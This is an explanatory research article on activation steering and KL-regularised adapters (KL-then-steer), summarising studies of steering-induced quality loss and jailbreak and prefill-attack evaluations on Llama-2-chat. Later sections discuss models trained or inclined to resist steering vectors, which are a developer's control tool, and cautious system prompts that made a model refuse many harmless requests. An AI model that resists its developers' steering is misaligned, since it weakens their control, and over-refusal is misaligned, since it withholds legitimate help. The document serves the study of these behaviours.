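# Preserving output quality in steered language models with KL-regularised adapters

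## What is steering, and why does it make a model's output worse?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it. A developer adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which can make its answers more cautious, for example, or less ready to agree with the user. As a side effect, strong steering makes the answers less accurate and less fluent, and at higher strengths they break down into repeated words.

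One remedy is to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, so that on ordinary requests the steered model's output probabilities stay close to those of the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, which gives KL-regularised adapters their name. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) introduced this remedy as KL-then-steer (KTS).

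### Activations and next-token distributions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a vector of numbers, and each layer of the network updates that vector. These vectors are the model's hidden activations, or hidden states. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 entries.

After the last layer the model multiplies the activation h at the current position by a matrix W and adds a vector b, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

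P(next token) = softmax(Wh + b)

At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The model draws a token from it, appends the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. Steering at an early layer alters an activation that all the later layers then process, so it affects the text only by changing this distribution.

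### How a steering vector is built and added

The usual recipe needs two sets of examples, one showing the behaviour the developer wants and one showing its opposite. Stickland and colleagues wanted a more cautious model, so they took harmful requests (how to hotwire a car, for instance) and gave each both a refusal and a compliant answer. They ran the texts through the model, recorded the activation at the final token of each, and subtracted one average from the other:

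v = mean activation on refusals − mean activation on compliant answers

The subtraction cancels much of what the two sets share, such as the subject of the requests. What remains is, ideally, the direction in which refusing differs from complying. When the model later answers a new request, the developer replaces the activation h with

h' = h + kv

where k is the steering strength. A positive k pushes towards refusal, a negative k pushes away from it, and k = 0 gives back the original model.

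An earlier version of the method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), takes the vector from a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise from any one pair. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions, identical except for the answer letter at the end. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses this averaging method for its own vectors.

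Researchers differ on where to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer, picked one, and added the vector there at every position after the user's prompt. Stickland and colleagues added it to layers 2 to 22 of a 32-layer model, at every position including those in the prompt.

Steering can have a large effect, but the effect varies between behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 held-out questions about corrigibility (whether a model accepts changes to itself). The model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at k = 1 and 0.45 at k = −1. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the averages were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so steering at k = 1 did not increase it.

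### Why developers want it

Steering takes little compute. Building a vector requires only forward passes through the model, with no training. Panickssery and colleagues built one in less than five minutes on one GPU, whereas fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs. Applying the vector takes one addition per entry of the activation at each steered layer, and a developer can adjust the steering strength at any time by changing k.

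Stickland and colleagues value steering mainly because a server can process many requests together and still add a different vector, or none, to each. Suppose users discover a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing harmful requests that gets past the model's safety training. Retraining the model against it may change the answers every user gets. The alternative is to run a classifier on incoming requests and steer only the suspicious ones. But the classifier will wrongly flag some harmless requests, and steering will make the answers to those worse, so the steered model still needs to answer ordinary questions well.

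### Why quality falls

Training adjusts each layer to work with the activations that earlier layers produce. Steering changes those activations, so later layers receive inputs they did not receive in training, and Stickland and colleagues find it unsurprising that performance drops. The change is often large. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself to have its effect.

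In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this explanation more exact. They assume that natural activations lie on or near a thin region of the space of possible activations (a manifold), and that the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably the further it lies from that region. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They measured the model's preference for the concept by the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and its utility by their sum, since either answer would be a sensible reply. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference first grew in proportion to k and then flattened out, while utility peaked near k = 0 and declined on both sides. Past a certain strength, more steering therefore increases preference very little but still lowers quality. The curves they derived from their assumptions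 fit the measurements closely, though this supports the assumptions only indirectly.

Luo and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic samples, on one billion activations from a Llama model. They then added noise to steered activations and used the diffusion model to remove it, which moved the activations back towards the natural range. For the same steering effect, the output was more fluent, whether they steered sentiment, persona or individual features of the model. This suggests that distance from natural activations does harm fluency. The correction did not fully restore it, though. In one comparison, where they steered Llama 8B towards an "evil" persona, the corrected model at k = 3 and the uncorrected model at k = 2 both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

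A second cause is that the formula adds the same term, kv, at every token, whatever the text. A digit in a sum and the word "the" get the same push as the first word of a refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the related criticism that simple addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. Addition applies the full vector even when the model was about to refuse anyway.

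### What happens to steered summaries

Panickssery and colleagues found that steering had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but they noticed that larger multipliers made open-ended answers worse. A multiple-choice answer depends on one token, but in longer text every token is steered and becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up. Stickland and colleagues also measured a drop in the quality of open-ended answers from Llama-2-chat-7b.

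Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, studied how steering affects the quality of summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, towards or away from a topic, positive sentiment, toxicity and simple language, at strengths from −5 to 5. They measured each summary's perplexity (how improbable the text is according to a language model) and its share of distinct word pairs, which drops when the text is repetitive. They also compared each summary with a reference, using ROUGE for shared wording and BERTScore for similar meaning.

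In every model, quality fell substantially once k went beyond 2 in either direction. To check the automatic measures, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade a sample of summaries from 0 to 1. These are its average scores under steering for simple language:

| Steering strength k | Faithfulness to source | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
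| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Mild steering barely reduces output quality here, and the summaries get no simpler beyond k = 0.5. At k = 5 they are harder to read than the unsteered summaries, even though the steering was meant to simplify them.

The decline has two stages. First, the models invent facts that suit the steering direction. For example, when Llama-3.2-1B was steered towards positive sentiment at k = 1.5, it summarised an article about criticism of the airline Finnair by saying that Finnair had received praise. Human readers checked 25 summaries per setting and found that this model contradicted the source 4 times without steering, 10 times with sentiment steering at k = −1.5, and 9 times at k = 1.5. For Llama-3.1-8B the counts were 1, 3 and 4.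 This agrees with the wider finding that steering harms larger models' output less, although the counts are too small to be strong evidence. In the second stage, at higher strengths, the text collapses into loops of words associated with the vector. Toxicity steering reached this stage soonest. It had to work against the models' safety training, and the strengths that overcame this training mostly produced repeated swear words.

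Prompts that asked for the same properties had a negligible effect on quality, which suggests that the properties themselves don't cause the damage. This evidence is weaker for the smaller models, where prompts also achieved less than strong steering did. Braun and colleagues also tested whether steering every token adds to the damage. They skipped tokens whose activation already lay further in the desired direction than the average positive training example. This reduced the damage but weakened the control, so evidently only some of the skipped steering was unnecessary. All these results come from layers chosen by rule of thumb, and a careful search might find a better balance between control and quality.

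### LoRA

KL-then-steer uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of adapter that *LoRA* (2021) introduced as a lighter alternative to retraining a whole model. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA, and training changes only B and A. Their shared inner dimension is the rank r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank of 128 means about 1 million trainable numbers, and a rank of 1 means 8,192, twice the length of a steering vector. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, and it does not slow the model down in use. LoRA's contribution, BAh, depends on the activation h, unlike the constant kv that steering adds, so an adapter can respond differently to different text. That alone does not protect quality, because the outcome depends on what the adapter is trained to do.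 When Xu and colleagues scaled LoRA updates up and down as they had scaled vectors, utility fell in much the same way.

### KL divergence

To train an adapter that limits the damage, one needs a number for how far steering has moved the model. The length of kv is a poor choice, because two vectors of equal length can change the token probabilities by very different amounts, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026). A vector that raises the score of every token equally changes nothing at all. KL divergence compares the output distributions themselves. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

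KL(P || Q) = Σ P(i) ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

with the sum running over all tokens i. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so there are two divergences between a steered and an original model. Reverse KL is KL(steered || original), and forward KL is KL(original || steered).

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, to which the original model gives probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the steered model 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

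| Token | Original | Steered | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) = −0.1682 | 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.2355 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.1216 | 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.0811 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.1386 | 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.0693 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | **0.092 nats** | **0.085 nats** |

The two results are close because the distributions are close. They differ more when one model gives almost no probability to a token that the other produces fairly often. For example, if the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, and steering raises the last to 0.1 by lowering the first to 0.8, reverse KL is about 0.37 nats and forward KL about 0.10. If steering makes the opposite change, lowering the last token from 0.1 to 0.001 and raising the first from 0.8 to 0.899, the two values swap. Reverse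 KL therefore penalises a steered model most for producing tokens the original would almost never produce, while forward KL penalises it most for no longer producing tokens the original would.

A response consists of many tokens, and its KL divergence follows from a chain rule, which Entesari and colleagues state for the reverse direction:

KL(steered || original) for the whole response = Σ over t of E[ KL(steered || original) at token t ]

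The expectation E averages over prefixes, meaning the text before token t, which the steered model must generate. For forward KL, the original model generates them instead, because prefixes always come from the first distribution in the KL divergence. The per-token values are summed over the answer, so if each token of a 200-token answer contributed the 0.092 nats from the example, the total would be about 18 nats.

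The prefixes also complicate training, because changing the steered model alters both its probabilities on a given prefix and which prefixes it writes. Entesari and colleagues show that the second effect adds a term to the gradient that is noisy to estimate from samples. Comparing the two models on text from a fixed dataset avoids this noise, but training then no longer minimises the KL divergence over the steered model's own responses.

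## How is an adapter trained so that steering disturbs the model less?

KL-then-steer trains the adapter while steering is on. At each training step, a random steering vector shifts the model's activations, and an optimiser adjusts the adapter to bring the output probabilities back towards those of the original model. Training runs almost entirely on benign prompts, because steering should change nothing on those prompts. After training, the adapter stays in place for every request, and the developer steers the adapted model by adding kv as usual.

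Training minimises

loss = E[ KL( adapted model with kv added || original model ) ]

where E averages over steering vectors, steering strengths and benign conversations. Only the adapter's parameters change, and the frozen original model supplies the reference. Because the loss is a reverse KL, it weighs heavily on the loops of repeated words that strong steering causes, which the original model would almost never write.

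### One training step

Stickland and colleagues repeat these steps about 13,000 times:

1. Pick a concept at random from a stored list of bad ones, such as crime or anger.
2. Draw 5 to 10 sentences about it, and pair each with a random sentence about a harmless concept, such as tennis or science.
3. Compute the vector v from these pairs, again as a difference of average activations.
4. Draw the strength k at random from the range −c to c, where c is the maximum steering strength.
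5. Take a batch of ordinary conversations and run the adapted model on it with kv added.
6. Run the original model on the same text without a vector, and compute the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions.
7. Change the adapter's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this number.

In one batch out of eight, they add no vector and compare the adapted model directly with the original. All conversations in a minibatch share one vector, but gradients accumulate over several minibatches before each update, so an update can reflect more than one vector.

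In the three-token example from the previous section, steering changed the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, at a reverse KL of 0.092 nats. If training moves the steered probabilities halfway back, to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the KL falls to 0.024 nats, about a quarter of its earlier value. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change. Batches with k near −c or c therefore contribute most of the loss, and any weak steering effect that remains adds very little.

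The conversations come from a fixed dataset, which avoids the noisy gradient term that sampling from the steered model would add. But the adapter is not trained to recover from the steered model's own mistakes, since the text before each token is always sensible.

### Which vectors to train on

The adapter is trained on vectors built from sentences about crime or tennis, but the developer later steers with different ones, such as the refusal vector, which is built from pairs of refusals and compliant answers. The adapter must therefore work with vectors it was not trained on. Otherwise, every new vector would need its own training run, and steering would lose its main advantage over retraining. Building each training vector from only a few sentence pairs presumably helps the adapter generalise, because different samples of pairs for the same concept give somewhat different vectors.

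Stickland and colleagues tried two lists of concepts. The longer list contains all the concepts, and the shorter one contains only those whose vectors made the model answer harmful requests in early tests. They reasoned that adapting the model to a narrow set of vectors would do less harm to its general abilities.

Drawing k at random from a range symmetric around zero lets one adapter handle different steering strengths in both directions. If every batch used the same vector at the same strength, the adapter could learn a fixed push in the opposite direction, which would cancel the steering during training but still affect requests without steering. Making k negative as often as positive prevents this, because a fixed push would then make the disturbance worse on half the batches.

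The unsteered batches guard against the same problem more directly, because they penalise any change the adapter makes when no vector is present. Stickland and colleagues chose between the settings by running four trained models without steering on MT-Bench, a test of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10. The original model scored 6.53.

| Concepts behind the training vectors | Batches without steering | MT-Bench score, unsteered |
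|---|---|---|
| Only those that elicited harmful answers | 12.5% | 6.63 |
| Only those that elicited harmful answers | 0% | 6.44 |
| All | 12.5% | 6.49 |
| All | 0% | 6.44 |

Stickland and colleagues chose the first setting for all their other experiments, but the table is only weak evidence for that choice. Training pulls the adapter towards the original model and does not reward improving on it, so the extra 0.10 in the first row is probably noise. If so, the 0.05 difference between the last two rows means little, and even the 0.19 difference between the first two is uncertain. Stickland and colleagues suggest that the unsteered batches help because the model specialises less in being steered. They report only these unsteered scores for the three rejected settings, so it is unknown whether any of them would have preserved more quality under steering, or a stronger steering effect.

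### The adapter and its training settings

The adapter is a rank-128 LoRA on the key and value matrices in the attention layers of Llama-2-chat-7b. Attention lets each position draw information from earlier positions. The keys help determine which positions it draws from, and the values determine what information it gets. With two matrices in each of 32 layers, the adapter has about 67 million trainable parameters, equal to 1% of the model's parameter count.

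Stickland and colleagues cite the original LoRA work as precedent for this choice, though that work mainly adapted the value matrices and the query matrices, whose outputs attention compares with the keys. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stay frozen and still receive activations that contain the steering vector, so the adapter can compensate only through attention. For example, it can change the values so that they carry part of the vector's opposite.

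In KTS every request uses the same adapter, so the developer can merge it into the model's weights once and then vary only the vector. Stickland and colleagues estimate that applying a separate rank-128 adapter for each request would take about 512 times as much computation as adding a vector.

The adapter is trained for one pass, in batches of 16, over 200,000 examples from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations on general subjects. The optimiser is Adam, which scales the step size separately for each parameter, and the learning rate is 1e-5, because lower rates worked better in early experiments. For comparison, another rank-128 LoRA was trained to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of better and worse answers and a learning rate ten times higher. That took about 50 minutes on 768 examples, while the KTS adapter took about 12 hours on a single GPU. A developer needs to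 train the KTS adapter only once per model, provided that it carries over to new vectors.

### Other ways to match the original model

A simpler method would have the original model write answers and train the steered model to reproduce them. In early experiments, Stickland and colleagues found this kind of supervised matching less effective than the KL loss. A written answer shows only one token at each position, whereas the KL loss uses the probabilities of all tokens. If the original model gives a token a probability of 0.2, the steered model has to see many sampled answers before it can match that number. The direction differs too. Averaged over many answers from the original, the supervised loss equals forward KL plus a constant:

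E[ −ln P(answer | steered) ] = KL(original || steered) + entropy of the original

The entropy depends only on the original model, so training cannot change it. The comparison therefore changed both the noise and the direction, and the result does not show which of them made supervised matching worse.

Stickland and colleagues, who presented KTS as a workshop poster at NeurIPS 2024, also tried a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In PPO, the model writes its own answers and a reward determines how its parameters change. The variant gave similar results but ran about ten times slower, so training on fixed conversations instead of the model's own text may do little harm. The evidence is weak because they describe both tests as brief or preliminary and give no scores for them.

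### Why does steering still work after this training?

The loss is lowest when the vector has no effect. A perfectly trained adapter would therefore make the model give the same answers with and without steering, and the developer would lose the control that the method was meant to preserve. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, the training reduces the effect of steering vectors on any behaviour. In practice, they found that steering still worked on jailbreak prompts. Their explanation is that the adapter was trained on ordinary questions from UltraChat, which look very different from jailbreak prompts, so it did not learn to resist steering on jailbreak prompts.

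This explanation is incomplete. The absence of jailbreaks from the training data means only that the loss does not depend on what the adapter does on jailbreaks. The loss would be the same whether the adapter cancelled the steering vector only on ordinary questions or on every prompt.

A toy case, which does not come from their paper, shows how far cancellation can spread. Take a model with a single linear layer that turns an activation h into token scores Wh. An adapter changes W to W + BA, and steering adds kv to h. Two sets of scores give the same probabilities if they differ by the same number for every token, so the KL loss is zero when

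(W + BA)(h + kv) = Wh + s1

for every benign h and every k in the range. Here **1** is a vector of ones, which the formula writes as 1, and s is a number that may vary with h and k. Subtracting the equation for k = 0 from the equation for any other k leaves

k(W + BA)v = s'1

where s' is the difference between the two values of s. The adapted layer now turns the steering vector into an equal rise in every token's score, which softmax ignores. The activation h has dropped out of the equation, so the result also holds for prompts that were never in the training data. In this model, perfect training on benign prompts removes the effect of steering on jailbreaks too.

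Numbers make the consequence easier to see. Let the model choose between two first words, "Sure" and "Sorry", and let the two entries of the activation be their scores. The steering vector (0, 1) raises the score of "Sorry". Benign prompts have the activation (2, 0) and a harmful prompt has (1, 1). An adapter of rank 1 can reach zero loss on the benign prompts by removing the second entry from the calculation, so that "Sorry" always scores 0. The model then answers "Sorry" with these probabilities:

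| Model | Benign prompt | Harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no steering | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Original, k = 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Adapted, no steering | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Adapted, k = 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The results in the benign column are exactly what the loss requires. On the harmful prompt, steering no longer has any effect, and the model has also lost some of its own caution, because that caution used the same direction as the steering vector.

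The real KTS model behaves differently. Without steering, jailbreaks succeeded against it 20.4% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the original model, and steering still lowered that rate. Any remaining effect of a training vector must therefore come from an imperfect fit or the network's nonlinearity. Vectors used for steering after training could also keep an effect because they point partly in directions absent from the adapter's training, but in a linear layer this would shift the scores on benign prompts by the same amount.

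### Imperfect cancellation

The adapter probably cannot learn to cancel a training vector completely. Such a vector is, for example, the average activation on sentences about crime minus the average on sentences about harmless subjects. A linear layer that ignored this vector would give the same average token scores after both kinds of sentence, so it could not match the original model on ordinary conversations about crime and tennis. Training would therefore reach a compromise in which the vector keeps some of its effect. The KTS model's answers to ordinary questions do still get worse under strong steering, so the cancellation is incomplete even on those questions.

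A small remaining effect of steering can matter much more on a jailbreak than on an ordinary question. Suppose that steering still raises the score of "Sorry" by 1 compared with "Sure". If the original probability of "Sorry" is 0.001, as it might be for a harmless question, it rises to 0.0027, and the reverse KL is about 0.001 nats. If the model is undecided, as it might be on a jailbreak, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and the KL is about 0.11 nats, roughly a hundred times larger. Training on benign prompts would therefore hardly penalise an effect that could still turn some jailbreak answers into refusals. This would explain Stickland and colleagues' result without any special treatment of unfamiliar prompts, though nobody has measured whether this happens in the KTS model.

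### Cancellation that depends on the prompt

A real network has many layers with nonlinear functions between them, so an adapter can cancel the steering vector on one kind of text and leave it in place on another. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with weight changes in the gated feed-forward layers of models such as Llama. Part of such a layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W_g. A small shift Δh in the activation adds W_g Δh to the result, and a small change ΔW_g in the weights adds (ΔW_g)h. The rest of the layer processes both additions in the same way, so a small weight update can have the same effect as a small activation shift. By the same reasoning, it can undo one. But (ΔW_g)h depends on the activation, so an update that undoes the shift on ordinary chat may undo less of it on a jailbreak.

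The comparison applies only roughly to KTS, whose adapter sits in the attention layers. It also assumes small changes, while a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation itself. A fixed (ΔW_g)h can offset steering of only one strength and sign. To handle a random k, the adapter needs the term k(ΔW_g)v, the product of the weight change and the steering vector, which an approximation for small changes leaves out.

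A nonlinear adapter might also do the opposite and block steering on every prompt, by responding to any activation that lies unusually far along the vector. It would leave the unsteered model intact and have the same low loss on benign data. Experiments are needed to determine which solution training finds.

*full_7b* (JacoDuToit, 2026), an unreviewed model card on Hugging Face, describes an experiment similar to KTS but intended to block steering. The author trained a rank-16 LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while injecting vectors at one layer in 70% of the examples, and rewarded the model for reproducing the answers it gave without steering. At strength 1.0, the share of answers that followed the vector fell from 79% to 2% for vectors from training and from 81% to 23% for new ones. Without steering, the model still answered all 17 test questions correctly. Such training can therefore nearly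 eliminate steering with the training vectors, and much of the resistance carries over to new vectors, but less of it carries over to higher strengths. Training used strengths up to 1.2, and at 1.6 the new vectors still succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 66% before training. The card reports no tests on jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether the resistance extends to unfamiliar prompts.

### Can training on unrelated text affect steering everywhere?

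Other evidence suggests that it can. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though the outputs are unrelated to the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace this to a steering vector. For example, they told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait, then trained a copy of the same model on 10,000 of these outputs with a rank-8 LoRA. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

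To find out what the student had learned, Blank and colleagues compared the teacher's vector, the average shift that the system prompt causes in its activations, with the student's vector, the average shift that training causes in its activations. The two became steadily more alike during training. For students that learned from a neutral teacher's numbers, the similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model produced much of the preference. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the behaviour, and removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

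They then replaced the system prompt with a steering vector. The students learned every vector, even random ones, but their behaviour changed recognisably only when the vector had a clear meaning for the model, such as happiness or talking like a pirate. They propose that steered text gives the training gradient a small but consistent component along the vector, and that these components add up over many examples.

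Blank and colleagues' experiments resemble KTS, which uses both LoRA and Adam. In their experiments, the vector transferred less consistently when they trained all the model's weights instead of a LoRA, and plain gradient descent failed where Adam succeeded. KTS reverses the roles, however, by steering the student and not the reference, so each training step presumably pushes the adapter against the current vector. Blank and colleagues' students learned from number sequences and changed their answers to questions about animals, so a push learned from ordinary chat might well affect responses to jailbreaks too. That would count against the explanation that jailbreaks escape because they are unfamiliar.

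This is an inference, since Blank and colleagues did not study KTS. Their teachers used one fixed vector, whereas KTS changes the vector from batch to batch and reverses its sign at random, so fixed pushes should largely cancel out. An adapter that has to respond to k may also generalise differently from one that learns a constant shift. Their account is also incomplete, because the vector does not explain the whole effect in Qwen, the effect was much weaker in Gemma, and they cannot say why the transfer depends on Adam's scaling of individual parameters.

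### Fluency without resistance

An adapter can keep a steered model fluent without cancelling the vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models with LoRA to report when someone had injected a vector and which concept it stood for. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. At the highest strength, 55% of the answers from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, but they gave the wrong answer they were steered towards more often than the originals did, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Training also harmed the models in other ways. Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score, for instance, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, so some of the extra wrong answers may reflect lost knowledge.

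Something similar could happen early in KTS training. Reverse KL penalises garbled text heavily, so restoring fluency removes a large part of the loss, while removing the last of the vector's intended effect reduces it much less. One pass through the data at a low learning rate might therefore restore fluency and leave some of the intended effect in place. If so, KTS works partly because training stops early enough, and a longer run could weaken the steering. Stickland and colleagues do not report how the steering effect changes during training, which would test this directly.

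Fonseca Rivera and Africa think that a model will probably resist steering only if training rewards correct answers despite the vector, and the KTS loss comes close to doing so. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that some models already resist a little. Llama-3.3-70B broke off and explicitly corrected itself in 3.8% of steered answers, and fine-tuning on examples of self-correction strengthened this tendency. They warn that such resistance could block useful steering as well as attacks, because the model cannot distinguish the two. The KTS loss has no term for the target behaviour, so it does not distinguish them either. *STR* (2026) adds such a term in its method, Supervised Transcoder Replacement.

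## How much quality did the first such adapter save?

Stickland and colleagues tested KTS in 2024 on a single model, Llama-2-chat-7b. At a moderate steering strength, the adapter prevented about four-fifths of the loss in answer quality that steering would otherwise have caused, and at a higher strength it prevented about a quarter. Steering still reduced jailbreaks after the training, but the effect was small. At the moderate strength, jailbreaks succeeded about an eighth less often than against the original model without steering. A LoRA trained directly to refuse harmful requests prevented more jailbreaks at the same answer quality.

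### How they tested safety and quality

Llama-2-chat-7b had already been through extensive safety training, so most harmful requests failed even without steering. For a first test, Stickland and colleagues listed 14 kinds of unwanted behaviour, from helping with crimes to claiming access to the internet, and used language models to generate 20 to 40 requests of each kind. They then applied ten published jailbreak templates to the requests about illegal activity, racial bias and bias against nationalities. The test also included the plain requests of all 14 kinds. If every template was applied to every request in the three categories, the test had roughly 900 to 1,800 prompts. The researchers kept the templates out of training to imitate attacks that users discover after a model's release.

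GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each answer from 1 to 4, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers graded 3 or 4. The grading instructions describe a chatbot for a family-friendly company, so an answer can get a 3 merely for mentioning an ability the model lacks. Nonsense counts as harmless under the same instructions, so the ASR falls when steering garbles an answer, even if the model has not refused anything.

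The second test is a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model continues it. Stickland and colleagues took 50 harmful requests and had Mistral-7b-instruct, a model without safety training, write the first 50 tokens of each answer. Llama then continued the text, and GPT-4 Turbo rated from 0 to 1 how far the result fulfilled the request. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on the unsteered model, compared with 20% for the templates. With only 50 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2 percentage points.

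They again measured answer quality with MT-Bench, whose questions cover subjects such as roleplay, maths and coding. They steered the model on all of these harmless questions, as would happen if a classifier flagged every one by mistake. They note that losing one point on MT-Bench is in some cases roughly equivalent to halving the computation used for pre-training.

### Quality at each steering strength

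In these results a negative k makes the model more cautious. That contradicts the paper's formula, where a positive k pushes towards refusal. Presumably the code subtracts the two averages in the opposite order. The tables below keep the published signs.

| Model | k | MT-Bench | Jailbreak ASR (%) | Prefill ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6.53 | 20.3 | 92 |
| Original | −0.25 | 6.24 | 19.5 | 88 |
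| Original | −0.5 | 6.05 | 19.3 | 86 |
| Original | −0.75 | 4.67 | 17.6 | 74 |
| KTS | 0 | 6.63 | 20.4 | 90 |
| KTS | −0.5 | 6.43 | 17.7 | 88 |
| KTS | −0.75 | 5.17 | 17.6 | 74 |

At k = −0.5, steering lowered the original model's score by 0.48 points. The KTS model scored 0.10 below the unsteered original, so the adapter recovered 0.38 points, or 79% of the loss. At k = −0.75, the original lost 1.86 points and the KTS model lost 1.36, a recovery of 27%.

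These percentages slightly overstate the adapter's benefit because, before steering, the KTS model scored 0.10 points higher than the original. Measured from its own unsteered score, the KTS model lost 0.20 points at k = −0.5 and 1.46 at k = −0.75, so the adapter reduced the damage by 58% and 22% respectively. By either measure, it helped much more at the moderate strength. At k = −0.75, the steered KTS model still scored well below the original model steered at k = −0.5.

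KTS worked better here than steering the original model less, which can also protect quality. At k = −0.25, the original model scored 6.24, with a jailbreak ASR of 19.5%. The KTS model at k = −0.5 had a higher score, a lower jailbreak ASR and the same prefill ASR.

The apparent advantage depends on the attack. When both models have a jailbreak ASR of about 17.6%, the KTS model scores 6.43 and the original scores 4.67, a difference of 1.76 points. When both have a prefill ASR of 74%, the difference is only 0.50 points, because the KTS model also needs k = −0.75 to reach that rate.

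### Did steering keep its effect?

The KTS loss would have allowed the adapter to cancel the refusal vector on every prompt, including jailbreaks, but the table shows no sign of this. At equal strength, the KTS model's jailbreak ASR was no higher than the original's, and its prefill ASR differed by at most one request.

The safety gains are small compared with the uncertainty, and Stickland and colleagues give no error bars. On 900 to 1,800 prompts, a rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. If the two runs are treated as independent, the fall from 20.3% for the unsteered original to 17.7% for KTS at k = −0.5 is less than two standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because both models answered the same prompts. Steering the original at the same strength lowered its rate to 19.3%, which could easily be chance. On the prefill test,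 steering the KTS model at k = −0.5 stopped one attack out of 50.

At k = −0.75, the prefill ASR drops by more than ten points in both models, but MT-Bench also drops by more than a point. Some of the apparent safety gain may therefore come from broken text, which the first judge had to count as harmless and the second would be unlikely to rate as fulfilling a request. If so, the equal ASRs at this strength understate the benefit of KTS, because its answers were less damaged and more of its successes would be real refusals. Counting refusals and garbled answers separately would settle this.

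The unsteered KTS model's lead of 0.10 points over the original is probably noise. The quality savings of 0.38 and 0.50 points are several times as large, so they are less likely to be noise.

### Cautious system prompts

A developer can also use the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to ask the model to be careful. Stickland and colleagues tried two versions. One told the model that the next instruction seemed suspicious and that it could refuse. The other told it that the user had been flagged as suspicious and that it should be extremely cautious.

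Both prompts worked better against jailbreaks than steering, but they made answers to ordinary questions much worse. The warning about the instruction lowered jailbreak ASR to 11.6% and MT-Bench to 3.54. The warning about the user lowered them to 15.2% and 4.44. The model was refusing too many harmless requests. Neither prompt did much against prefill attacks, which still succeeded 90% and 88% of the time. Adding a mild steering vector (k = −0.25) lowered jailbreak ASR by a further 1.4 or 1.5 points and, oddly, raised MT-Bench by 0.24 and 0.30.

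These prompts are a harsh test of prompting because they described every MT-Bench question, or the person asking it, as suspicious, and the model behaved accordingly. Milder wording might have lowered quality less.

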